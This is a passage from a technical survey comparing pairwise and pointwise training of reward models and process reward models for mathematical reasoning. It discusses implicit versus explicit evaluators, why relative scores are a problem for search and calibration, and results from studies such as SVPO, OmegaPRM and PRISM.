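In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained evaluators to prefer responses that agreed with a given statement. They used only four agreeing and four disagreeing responses, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". Both kinds of evaluator ranked these perfectly, even for new statements. On reworded responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models had therefore mostly learned to prefer the wrong response, as expected from the negative multipliers. The experiment was close to a worst case, with only eight responses and 50 passes through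 the data.

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of evaluators on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the chat test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested evaluators that score a response by the probability of "Yes", like the single-token version of GenRM.

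| Training pairs | Test pairs | Scoring head | "Yes" token | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same dataset | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, RewardBench | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
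| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The "Yes" evaluators add no output layer, yet on new wording they behave much more like the explicit models. Generalisation seems to depend on whether the model reads the whole solution before producing a score or computes the score from the probabilities of the solution's own words. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding in *Generative Verifiers* that GenRM beat DPO.

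The fifth row is the most relevant to reasoning and has the most dramatic result, but most of its test problems had probably appeared in training. RewardMATH and the mathematics part of RewardBench use the same 500 problems, and Razin and colleagues drew their pairs at random. A scoring head could therefore do well by recognising a known right answer in new words, which would help explain how such small models reached 98.8%. GPT-4's phrasing also appears in the correct solutions in RewardMATH but in the incorrect ones in RewardBench, so an evaluator that had learned to favour it would tend to prefer the wrong solutions. The result is strong evidence that implicit models depend on wording, but weaker evidence that a scoring head can judge solutions to new problems.

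Among evaluators trained on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Most of that lead came from RewardBench, where the implicit models scored 73.7% on mathematics and 83.0% on code, compared with 51.3% and 75.4% for the explicit models. On RewardMATH, both scored 59%. Since both mathematics tests use the same problems, better mathematical judgement is unlikely to explain the lead, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it. The evidence so far supports the advantage of a scoring head well for new wording, but not for every kind of unfamiliar data.

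### Is judging easier than writing?

Before this work, several researchers had suggested another reason for the gap. Raising a solution's implicit reward also raises its probability, so an implicit model seems to have to learn to write correct solutions as well as recognise them. If writing them is harder, the model's judgements should be worse.

Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. Suppose a reference model writes a correct solution one time in a trillion. Training raises this to 2.7 in a trillion and leaves the probabilities of incorrect solutions almost unchanged. With β = 1, correct solutions score about 1 higher than incorrect ones, so the evaluator ranks every pair correctly but still almost never writes a correct solution.

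They then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B evaluators on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with a valid and an invalid route. On new networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%. The implicit models produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each network.

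The verifier that Hosseini and colleagues trained for V-STaR similarly became better at judging solutions but worse at solving problems itself. The need to generate text may still make DPO worse at training chat models, but it doesn't explain poor ranking.

Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between the evaluators, using Llama-3.1-8B on chat data. They gave the scoring head the average of the internal states at all tokens instead of the state at the last token, and they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. The gap on new wording remained in both cases. Dropping the reference model, which Liang and colleagues credit for SimPO's advantage over DPO, is therefore unlikely to remove the sensitivity to wording. Razin and colleagues didn't test SimPO's averaging over length.

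### Evaluators for agents

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on tasks in which a language model acts step by step, such as shopping on a website or running simulated science experiments. They trained evaluators based on Llama-3-8B on three tasks and tested them on those and six others. An agent made five attempts at each task, and the evaluator chose one. The overall score, which measures success or partial progress, was 52.7 for a single attempt, 54.7 with the implicit evaluator and 61.5 with the explicit one. The explicit evaluator scored higher on all nine tasks.

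The lead wasn't clearly larger on new tasks, averaging 7.4 points on the six unseen tasks and 7.5 on the three training tasks. These tests used an agent without task-specific training, whereas the evaluators had learned from the attempts of a fine-tuned agent. When Xia and colleagues used the fine-tuned agent on the three training tasks, the average lead was 3.4 points, and the evaluators tied at 94.8 on household tasks. Changing the agent may therefore matter as much as changing the task, although the test sets also differed for two of the three tasks.

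When Xia and colleagues increased the number of attempts on one planning game, the explicit evaluator's choices kept improving, while the implicit evaluator's eventually got worse.

The comparison is weak evidence about the scoring head because the evaluators also learned from different labels. The explicit evaluator learned from a value for each step, produced by a tree search, while the implicit one learned only from the final results of 16 attempts per task. Both used squared error, so the study doesn't test Bradley-Terry training either.

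### Do the results for DPO and SimPO conflict with this?

The DPO and SimPO evaluators in V-STaR and Math-Rev beat ones with a scoring head. But those scoring heads used pointwise training and LoRA, so the results don't contradict Razin and colleagues' findings.

Liang and colleagues found no significant difference between the gains on solutions from models that had supplied training data and the gains on solutions from other models. This seems at odds with a strong dependence on wording, but the training solutions came from several models, so the evaluators had seen many ways of writing the same argument. The new solutions also followed the familiar step-by-step format and answered problems from the same two datasets. Using a new model to write the solutions is a much milder change than deliberately paraphrasing them or switching which side GPT-4 wrote.

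The task matters too. In best-of-N, one model usually generates all the candidates, so they tend to share a style. An evaluator's preference for certain phrasing then does less harm than if the correct and incorrect solutions came from different sources.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tests reasoning more directly. Its training solutions used a special format that labelled steps with words such as "assess" and "verify". In best-of-N on solutions in that format, DPO was within 0.8 points of the study's explicit baseline, Q-RM, for all four base models. On ProcessBench, which uses a different format, Q-RM's F1 was 2.9 to 10.4 points higher than DPO's for three of the models and 0.2 lower for the fourth. The larger gaps fit the idea that implicit models handle unfamiliar text badly, but the change of format may not be the only cause, because ProcessBench also involves locating an error instead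 of choosing between full solutions.

In the same study, a log-ratio performed better when the researchers trained it on every partial solution. Its F1 on ProcessBench was then 0.3 to 6.7 points higher than Q-RM's for all four base models. A score computed from token probabilities may therefore need more training signal than whole-solution preferences provide.

To settle the question for reasoning, researchers would need to train models with DPO, SimPO and a scoring head on the same pairs, without LoRA, and compare their best-of-N choices on new problems. The candidates should include paraphrased solutions and solutions from unfamiliar models. Razin and colleagues come closest to this test, but they measured accuracy on pairs and probably reused training problems in testing.

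## When is it a problem that the scores are only relative?

An evaluator that ranks every pair of solutions correctly may still score one problem's solutions around 6 and another's around −3. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on these levels, so the gap between them may mean nothing. Whether this matters depends on which scores a developer needs to compare.

*Poolwise* (2026), which studies how reward models select responses across many prompts, describes the ambiguity in terms of variance. An evaluator's scores vary both between prompts and within them. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can make the between-prompt share of the variance anything from zero to almost 100%, without changing the Bradley-Terry loss or the order of any two responses to the same prompt. Squared error removes this freedom because it pulls each prompt's average score toward its average rating.

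### Choosing, stopping and rejecting

Relative scores are enough for best-of-N on a single problem. All N candidates' scores include the same unknown constant, so it doesn't affect which candidate ranks highest.

Combining the scores with voting is less safe. Suppose two solutions to the pen problem answer £15 and score 2 and 1, while three answer £18 and score 0.5 each. If we add up the scores for each answer, £15 wins by 3 to 1.5. If all five scores were 5 higher, £18 would win by 16.5 to 13, because the extra 5 is added three times for £18 and only twice for £15. Adding up e^s instead of each score s avoids this, since a shift then multiplies both totals by the same factor.

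Deciding when to stop sampling doesn't require a common zero either, if the rule adapts to each problem. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new response as a box that costs c to open. If the distribution of scores v is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold τ, chosen so that

E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

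At this threshold, τ, the expected gain from one more response equals its cost. Adding 5 to every score raises τ by 5, so the rule stops at the same response. A single threshold doesn't work for all prompts. Kalayci and colleagues found that median scores from the same reward model varied widely across 100 prompts, so they measured each score against the 99th percentile for its prompt. On two chat datasets, this matched the reward from best-of-N with 15–35% fewer responses on average.

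However, such a rule can't detect that a problem remains unsolved, because if every sampled solution is wrong, the one at the 99th percentile is wrong too. Relative scores also make it difficult to split a sampling budget between problems. If the best scores so far are 4 on one problem and 1 on another, giving the second problem more samples makes sense only if both scores are measured from the same zero point.

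Rejecting bad solutions also requires a common zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that best-of-N may return the least bad of many unacceptable responses. Their remedy is to let annotators reject all the responses they see. Rejection becomes an extra option with a fixed score of 0:

P(choosing response i) = e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

A positive score now means that an annotator would accept the response more often than reject it. With only one response, the formula becomes σ(s), so training reduces to pointwise cross-entropy. In mathematics, an answer key already provides such absolute judgements, but training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions discards part of that information.

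Rho and Lee's method samples in small batches, stops when a response passes a threshold, and can return nothing if none does. They tested it on the sentiment of film reviews. With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable responses accepted more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their method reduced false acceptances by 70%.

They also warn against rebalancing the data. Suppose annotators judge responses one at a time and reject 80% of them, and a developer then resamples the data to contain equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. This raises every ideal score by log 4, or 1.39, so a response with a 50% chance of acceptance appears to have an 80% chance. The scores of a pointwise evaluator trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions need correcting for the same kind of shift.

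Error detection needs scores to have the same zero point across steps as well as across problems. The usual method reports the first step that scores below a cutoff, which makes sense only if a given score means the same thing throughout the solution.

### What reinforcement learning does with the constant

Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample a group of solutions to each problem and subtract the group's average score from each solution's score. If four solutions score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1 and the differences, called advantages, are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Adding 10 to all four scores also adds 10 to the average, so the unknown constant cancels and the advantages stay the same.

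PPO subtracts a trained network's prediction of the reward from the reward. This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores only after the network has learned it. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO's updates can depend on this constant, while those of DPO and the paper's own pairwise method don't.

Subtracting the average score leaves the scale unchanged. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which learns rewards from images, justifies its pairwise loss by noting that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the best policy. But language model training usually penalizes moving away from a reference model, so multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's weight by 10. The scale of a Bradley-Terry evaluator's scores depends partly on how long it was trained, so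 developers have to adjust the penalty for each new evaluator.

GRPO, a widely used group-based algorithm, also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this is 1.41, so the advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whatever the scale of the scores. However, scores of 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99 give the same advantages, even though they are nearly equal and the differences may be noise. Even when all four solutions in a group are wrong, training makes the highest-scoring one more probable.

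Relative scores are a problem if the reward is a sum of step scores. If a constant adds one point to every step, longer solutions get more points, and the language model can raise its reward by writing more steps. Constants that vary from step to step can also distort comparisons between solutions in a group, because those solutions pass through different partial solutions.

### Why steps on different branches are harder to compare

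Training on pairs of full solutions to the same problem determines their scores only up to an unknown constant for each problem. When the pairs are candidate next steps that share a prefix, there is a separate unknown constant at every branching point, because adding the same amount to the scores of all the candidates there doesn't change the score differences that the loss depends on.

In the pen tree, working out the number of packs (A) and working out the price per pen (B) are both sound first steps, each with one correct and one incorrect continuation. Here are two evaluators that fit the pairs equally well:

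| Step | Answer | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: 5 × 3 = £15 | Right | 2 | 2 |
| A2: 5 + 3 = £8 | Wrong | −2 | −2 |
| B1: 60 × 0.25 = £15 | Right | 2 | −3 |
| B2: 60 × 0.25 = £12 | Wrong | −2 | −7 |

Both evaluators have a margin of 4 on every same-prefix pair, so they have the same loss and rank every training pair correctly. But a beam search that keeps two of the four partial solutions would keep A1 and B1 with Evaluator 1, and A1 and A2 with Evaluator 2. The second search discards a right answer (B1) and keeps a wrong one (A2).

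Combining the step scores doesn't help. Suppose both evaluators give the first steps, A and B, scores of 1 and 0.5. With Evaluator 2, the wrong solution through A2 beats the right one through B1 under all three common rules:

- **Sum:** −1 against −2.5
- **Minimum:** −2 against −3
- **Product, after a sigmoid:** 0.087 against 0.030

With Evaluator 1, the right solution wins under all three totals. The pairs therefore don't determine what any of these totals means, except when two solutions differ only in their last step. Looking for a sudden drop in score has the same problem, because the drop from one step to the next includes the difference between two unknown constants.

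An evaluator trained on these pairs learns that A1 is better than A2, but not whether A, the partial solution they both continue, was good. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines a step's score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and all the steps so far, so a score has the same meaning on every branch.

Relative scores cause no problem if a search only compares candidates under the same parent. Zhong and colleagues make this argument for MedCoast, whose evaluator compares candidates this way.

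### Why a network may still compare branches passably

The two evaluators in the table could each assign any scores. A real network computes every score with the same weights, so it can produce a different constant for each branch only by computing it from the text. The pairs don't directly train it to do so. If it learns to recognise a wrong multiplication on one branch, it will probably lower the score by a similar amount for the same mistake on another.

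Training on same-prefix pairs helps most with errors in the newest step. Such a pair does little to teach the network to penalise an earlier error, because both candidates contain it. The network may still have learned to penalise that error from an earlier pair, in which the wrong step was the newest. Whether that penalty persists in the scores of later steps depends on how the network generalises.

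Bounding the scores can also limit how far they shift together without changing the margin between them. In rStar-Math, scores must lie between −1 and 1. If the better step scores 0.9 and the worse one −0.9, both can shift by at most 0.1, whereas scores of 0.2 and −0.2 could shift by 0.8. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the margin toward its maximum, which leaves less room for such shifts. rStar-Math also compares final steps from different branches, which constrains their scores relative to each other.

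### An experiment with siblings and cousins

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an evaluator learns from pairs alone. Its method, SVPO, ran a tree search on 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to write solutions and to score steps. A small scoring head produced the scores, which ranged from −1 to 1.

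The scoring head, which they call a value model, learned from two losses. Squared error fitted each score to the step's search value. A pairwise loss then compared steps with the same prefix:

loss = max(0, γ − [V(better) − V(worse)])

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the better step's score exceeds the worse step's by γ. Like the Bradley-Terry objective, it depends only on the difference between two scores, so it leaves the same constants undetermined. A DPO loss on the same pairs simultaneously trained the model to write better steps.

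Chen and colleagues used the value model in a beam search that considers five candidates for each next step. If the search keeps one partial solution, all five candidates continue it and are siblings. If it keeps three, it must also compare candidates that continue different partial solutions, called cousins in the paper. The last two columns are for harder test sets from outside the training data.

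| Value model trained with | Partial solutions kept | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 1 | 85.9% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Both losses | 3 | 86.5% | 67.2% | 55.3% | 40.8% |
| Squared error only | 1 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 49.6% | 34.9% |
| Squared error only | 3 | 85.2% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 37.5% |
| Pairwise loss only | 1 | 83.8% | 60.5% | 52.2% | 30.8% |
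| Pairwise loss only | 3 | 82.1% | 56.7% | 45.7% | 28.6% |

Keeping three partial solutions lowered accuracy on all four test sets, by 1.7 to 6.5 points, when the evaluator was trained with the pairwise loss alone, even though the extra computation should help. It raised accuracy on all four with both losses and on three with squared error alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that an evaluator trained only on preferences may lose the ability to compare cousins.

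The unknown constants would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The pairwise-only model was worse than the squared-error model on three test sets even when the search kept one partial solution and compared only siblings. A generally weaker evaluator might also do worse with more candidates, because it has more chances to overrate a bad one. The scoring head also shares its network with the solution generator, so removing a loss may have changed the solutions too. A direct test would measure ranking accuracy separately for siblings and cousins.

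Adding the pairwise loss to squared error also helped, by 0.5 to 5.0 points when the search kept one partial solution. But the required lead, γ, had to be moderate, because a large γ pushed scores toward −1 or 1 and made candidates at the same level of the search hard to tell apart.

Chen and colleagues also compared the value model with the implicit reward from the same network, using new search trees for 200 questions from each of the GSM8K and MATH test sets. On the training pairs, the implicit reward and the pairwise-only value model were the most accurate. On the new pairs, the implicit reward did poorly, while the value model stayed relatively accurate even when trained only on pairs. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that a scoring head generalises better than an implicit reward. It also suggests that the pairwise-only model ranked siblings reasonably well, which makes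 the cousin explanation more plausible.

### Pairs that cross problems or branches

The simplest way to link two problems is to compare a solution to one with a solution to the other. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both items to answer the same prompt. They also prove that, when scores are normally distributed, comparisons across prompts have larger expected score differences and so produce more reliable labels.

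With an answer key, solutions to different problems can be paired without extra labelling. If the winner is a random correct solution from the whole dataset and the loser a random incorrect one, the ideal score is the log-odds of correctness plus a constant that is the same for all problems. Pairing steps across branches would likewise make scores comparable between steps with different parents. But an evaluator can then rank many pairs just by recognising which problem is easier, a shortcut that isn't available when both solutions are to the same problem.

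### Training on ratings and pairs together

Another option is to keep the same-problem pairs and add absolute labels, as SVPO does. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two scoring heads on one network. One is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective, and the other is trained with squared error to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The pairs and the ratings can come from different responses.

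One study trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B as reward models on chat preferences. Training a Bradley-Terry head and a rating head together, on 40,000 pairs and 20,000 rated responses, raised the Gemma model's Bradley-Terry accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench and from 58.4% to 62.7% on the benchmark's reasoning questions. Adding a required margin to the Bradley-Terry loss gave a higher reasoning score, 72.7%, without any ratings. The Mistral model's rating head improved from 66.0% to 79.9% overall, but only from 78.0% to 79.7% on reasoning.

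These tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether scores have become comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry head still has no fixed zero, because its own loss hasn't changed. Developers who need a threshold should take it from the rating head, or train a single output with both losses.

### Scores on a fixed scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9, which it reads from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher:

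P(a beats b) = Σᵢ P(a gets i) · P(b gets less than i)

Training maximises the probability that the better response gets a higher rating than the worse one, and a response's final score is its average rating under the model's predicted distribution. The fixed scale doesn't give the ratings an absolute meaning, because the loss is zero whether the model puts all its probability on 9 for the better response and 8 for the worse, or on 3 and 2. A second version therefore adds labels of bad, normal or good and trains the model to put its probability on ratings 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively.

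The study measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. On RewardBench, with responses sorted into the three quality levels, the expected calibration error was 26.7% for the original Qwen2.5-32B, 10.6% after training on preferences, and 5.2% after training with the quality labels. Most of the improvement came before training on any absolute labels. However, the comparison didn't include a Bradley-Terry model, whose raw scores aren't probabilities.

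Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across benchmarks. The quality labels added 1.2 to 3.6 points on the MATH part of a benchmark with checkable answers, depending on model size, but the effect on general chat was mixed. The study attributes the mixed results to noisy labels, since an AI had assigned most of them. In mathematics, an answer key could at least label answers right or wrong.

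### Centring the scores

Centring adds a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

penalty = η · (s(better) + s(worse))²

Here η is a small positive weight. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores toward zero, which fixes the constant for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) uses it to combine several reward models. If each model has its own constant for a prompt, taking their lowest or median score is meaningless. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a similar term so that disagreement among its scoring heads reflects uncertainty rather than arbitrary offsets.

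Centring the scores on zero is a convention. If the reward model is trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, a score of zero means roughly that the text provides no evidence either way, not that the solution has a 50% chance of being correct. A score of 1 then means a 23% chance of being correct on a problem the language model solves 10% of the time, and a 96% chance on one it solves 90% of the time. To turn the score into a probability, a developer would need a separate estimate of the problem's difficulty.

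Centring scores within same-prefix pairs can introduce ranking errors between steps from different prefixes. Suppose the two steps after a sound prefix succeed 90% and 60% of the time, and the two after a flawed prefix succeed 30% and 5% of the time. Centring the log-odds within each pair gives scores of 0.90 and −0.90 after the sound prefix, and 1.05 and −1.05 after the flawed one, so the step with a 30% chance of success scores higher than the step with a 90% chance.

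### Calibrating afterwards

A developer can also leave the evaluator unchanged and use a separate set of labelled solutions to learn how its scores relate to success. The simplest version fits a curve σ(a·s + b), where s is the score and a and b are the same for every problem. This corrects the scale and one overall shift, but can't undo a different shift for each problem. If a score of 2 means a 90% chance of being correct on one problem and a 10% chance on another, and the two cases are equally common, the best single curve gives 50% for both.

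Calibration therefore works best when scores already have roughly the same meaning across problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) adjusts PRM scores with quantile regression, which estimates a range for the chance of success as well as a typical value. It then gives more samples to partial solutions that look unlikely to succeed. On mathematics benchmarks, this reduced computation while maintaining accuracy, and calibration was crucial to that result. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) pursues the same goal with conditional optimal transport. Even evaluators meant to output probabilities may need this correction, because a loss that fixes the zero point in theory doesn't guarantee that a trained network will place it correctly.

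## Does pairwise training beat pointwise training in direct comparisons?

A fair test would train the same model twice on the same examples, once with a pairwise loss and once with a pointwise one. Few experiments come close. rStar-Math and MASPRM used different training steps for the two losses, and V-STaR also replaced the scoring head with token probabilities. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites a study in which pairwise training ranked speech recordings by quality more accurately than regression on scores. It also cites Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, where neither method consistently led to better play.

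### How the metric can decide the winner

Step accuracy is the share of steps that an evaluator correctly labels as right or wrong, so it requires a cutoff between the two. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the right order, which requires no cutoff. Pointwise training prepares an evaluator for tests of step accuracy, and pairwise training prepares it for tests of pair accuracy.

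An evaluator's accuracy on single solutions can differ greatly from its accuracy at ranking pairs. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a language model solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. An evaluator that recognises only a problem's difficulty can be right about 90% of solutions and still rank pairs of solutions to the same problem no better than guessing. A second evaluator ranks every such pair correctly, but scores all solutions to easy problems below the cutoff for correctness and all solutions to hard problems above it. It is right about only 10% of solutions, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent this.

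Real evaluators are less extreme, but smaller shifts in scores between problems also reduce step accuracy, even with the best single cutoff. Best-of-N selection, which needs no cutoff, is closer to pair accuracy.

### OmegaPRM

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared pairwise and pointwise losses by step accuracy in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Their method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It samples eight continuations from the midpoint. If any succeeds, the error must come later, and if none does, the error probably came earlier. The search repeats this test on the half that contains the error, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. The method keeps all the continuations in a tree, where many partial solutions have several candidate next steps. This produced 1.5 million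 step labels from the MATH training problems.

Luo and colleagues trained one PRM on soft labels, one on hard labels and one on pairs, then had each classify steps in a small test set built from other MATH problems. The soft-label PRM was right 70.1% of the time, the pairwise PRM 64.2% and the hard-label PRM 63.3%. The gap between the two pointwise PRMs, soft-label and hard-label, was therefore larger than the gap between either one and the pairwise PRM.

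The pairs had soft labels too. Suppose two steps have Monte Carlo values of 0.75 and 0.25, and a model continues each of them once. The first step alone succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the second alone with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The remaining 0.375 is the chance of a tie, in which both succeed or both fail. Giving each step half of the ties makes the first step's label 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. For values p and q, the general formula is

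label = ½ · (1 + p − q)

The shoot-out formula, which ignores ties, would give 0.9 for the same two steps. Counting ties lowers the target margin from 2.20 to 1.10. It also produces labels that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match exactly. For steps with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the target margin is 0.85 both between the first and second and between the second and third. The margin between the first and third would have to be 1.69, but the target from that pair's label is 2.20. Luo and colleagues use the formula only when both values are above zero, and treat a step with no successes as the clear loser.

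The pairwise PRM's deficit of 5.9 points is hard to interpret. Training on same-prefix pairs leaves an unknown constant in the scores at every branching point, and Luo and colleagues don't explain how they turned those scores into right-or-wrong verdicts. The PRM may have ranked steps well but judged them less accurately because its scores were at the wrong level. A best-of-N test of all three PRMs would have helped to settle this, but they report best-of-N-style results only for the PRM trained on soft labels. They used that PRM's scores as weights in a vote among 64 solutions, which raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 67.2% to 69.4%.

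### PRISM

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different metric. They argue that pointwise PRMs approve too many wrong steps. In PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of step labels are positive but only 14.2% of full solutions are correct, because a wrong solution often contains several sound steps before its first error. When a pointwise evaluator can't tell whether a step is right, its best guess is the overall rate of about 0.73, so it approves the step if the cutoff is 0.5.

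On PRMBench, a benchmark for judging single steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its judgements, accepted only 52% of correct steps but rejected 74% of incorrect ones.

#### Why wrong approvals might matter more

Agrawal and colleagues support their focus on false positives, the wrong steps or solutions that an evaluator accepts, with a theorem about best-of-N. It covers an evaluator that can only accept or reject, so best-of-N in effect picks at random among the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of wrong solutions that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts every correct solution, then as N grows, accuracy approaches

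p / (p + (1 − p) · α)

With p = 0.5, the limit on accuracy is 59% when α is 0.69 and 68% when α is 0.47. Sampling more solutions can't raise this limit. If the evaluator rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

This neat contrast holds only when the evaluator makes one kind of error. If it also rejects a share β of correct solutions, the limit becomes

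p · (1 − β) / [p · (1 − β) + (1 − p) · α]

In that case, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the ceiling. The theorem also describes real best-of-N only loosely, because most evaluators give graded scores and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score. The ceiling then depends on how many wrong solutions get the very highest scores, and hardly at all on how many pass a cutoff.

#### The loss and the pairs

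PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, uses what they call a step-contrastive loss:

loss = −log σ(r(correct step) − r(incorrect step))

This is the Bradley-Terry objective on same-prefix pairs, except that r is a probability between 0 and 1. The margin therefore stays between -1 and 1, and every pair's weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73.

Bounding r also makes the gradients on the winner's and loser's raw scores unequal, when they would usually be equal in size. Suppose r comes from a sigmoid or softmax, and the model scores a correct step at 0.95 and an incorrect one at 0.70. The curve is much flatter at 0.95, so the gradient pushes the incorrect step's raw score down about 4.4 times as hard as it pushes the correct step's up. A model that initially approves nearly everything will therefore mostly learn to lower its scores. We expect this to produce fewer false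 positives and more false negatives, regardless of whether the model's ranking improves.

Agrawal and colleagues defend the pairwise loss with an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a nearly correct one scores 0.80. Cross-entropy gives a loss of 1.77, nearly all of it from the second step, and pushes that step's score hard toward zero. They argue that this can suppress sound reasoning the two steps share, even though the steps are already ranked correctly. But a wrong step that scores 0.80 is also the kind of false positive they set out to remove, and cross-entropy, unlike the pairwise loss, penalizes it heavily.

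The first set of about 26,000 pairs came from the labelled steps in PRM800K. Using a later step from the same solution as a bad next step raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labels. In the pen problem, "So the pens cost £15" is true, but as a first line it skips the whole calculation, so the evaluator learns to score it below "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs". The added pairs therefore also train the evaluator to penalise skipped working, which isn't a mathematical error.

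PRISM scores each pair with the starting model, drops the pairs that model ranks wrongly, and trains on the rest from the largest margin to the smallest. The final training sets contain 12,000 and 132,000 pairs. The dropped pairs include mislabelled ones, but also the most convincing wrong steps, which the Bradley-Terry objective would have weighted most heavily.

#### What the loss contributed

The full method cut the Qwen PRM's false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Because it changes the data, the order of training and the loss together, the intermediate versions are more informative:

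| Further training of the Qwen PRM | Pairs | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss | 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, easy to hard | 12,000 | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss | 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 132,000 | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

In a separate test on identical steps, the false-positive rate was 67.3% with the pointwise loss and 61.8% with the pairwise loss. This 5.5-point difference is the least confounded estimate of the effect of the loss alone, and is about a quarter of the total reduction.

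On the larger dataset, PRISM's rate was 20 points lower than pointwise training's. The training order also differed, but order had made little difference with 12,000 pairs. The extra pairs seem to help mainly when the loss is pairwise, probably because "£15" is a poor example of an incorrect statement but a reasonable example of a worse next step.

Lower scores overall could explain some of the improvement, since PRISM rejected about three times as many correct steps as the original model, but not all of it. The average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps rose from 63.0% to 70.1%, and Agrawal and colleagues found a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of cutoffs. They also give a proof that pairwise training lowers false positives for any fixed share of accepted correct steps, but it assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and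 lowers those of incorrect ones by the same amount, which is most of what it needs to show.

The gains didn't carry over to ProcessBench. After the third round of training, the model found more errors but also rejected more error-free solutions, and its average F1 fell from about 73 to about 72.

PRISM raised accuracy by up to 22% in guided beam search and up to 33% in best-of-N. The gains were especially large when a Llama model, rather than a Qwen one, wrote the solutions. When Agrawal and colleagues used PRISM as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% using the original PRM, and 15.8% on MATH, compared with 14.2%. It scored slightly worse on two harder benchmarks. These tests compare PRISM with the original PRM, so they support the method as a whole but can't isolate the effect of the pairwise loss.

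### PQM's loss on new labels

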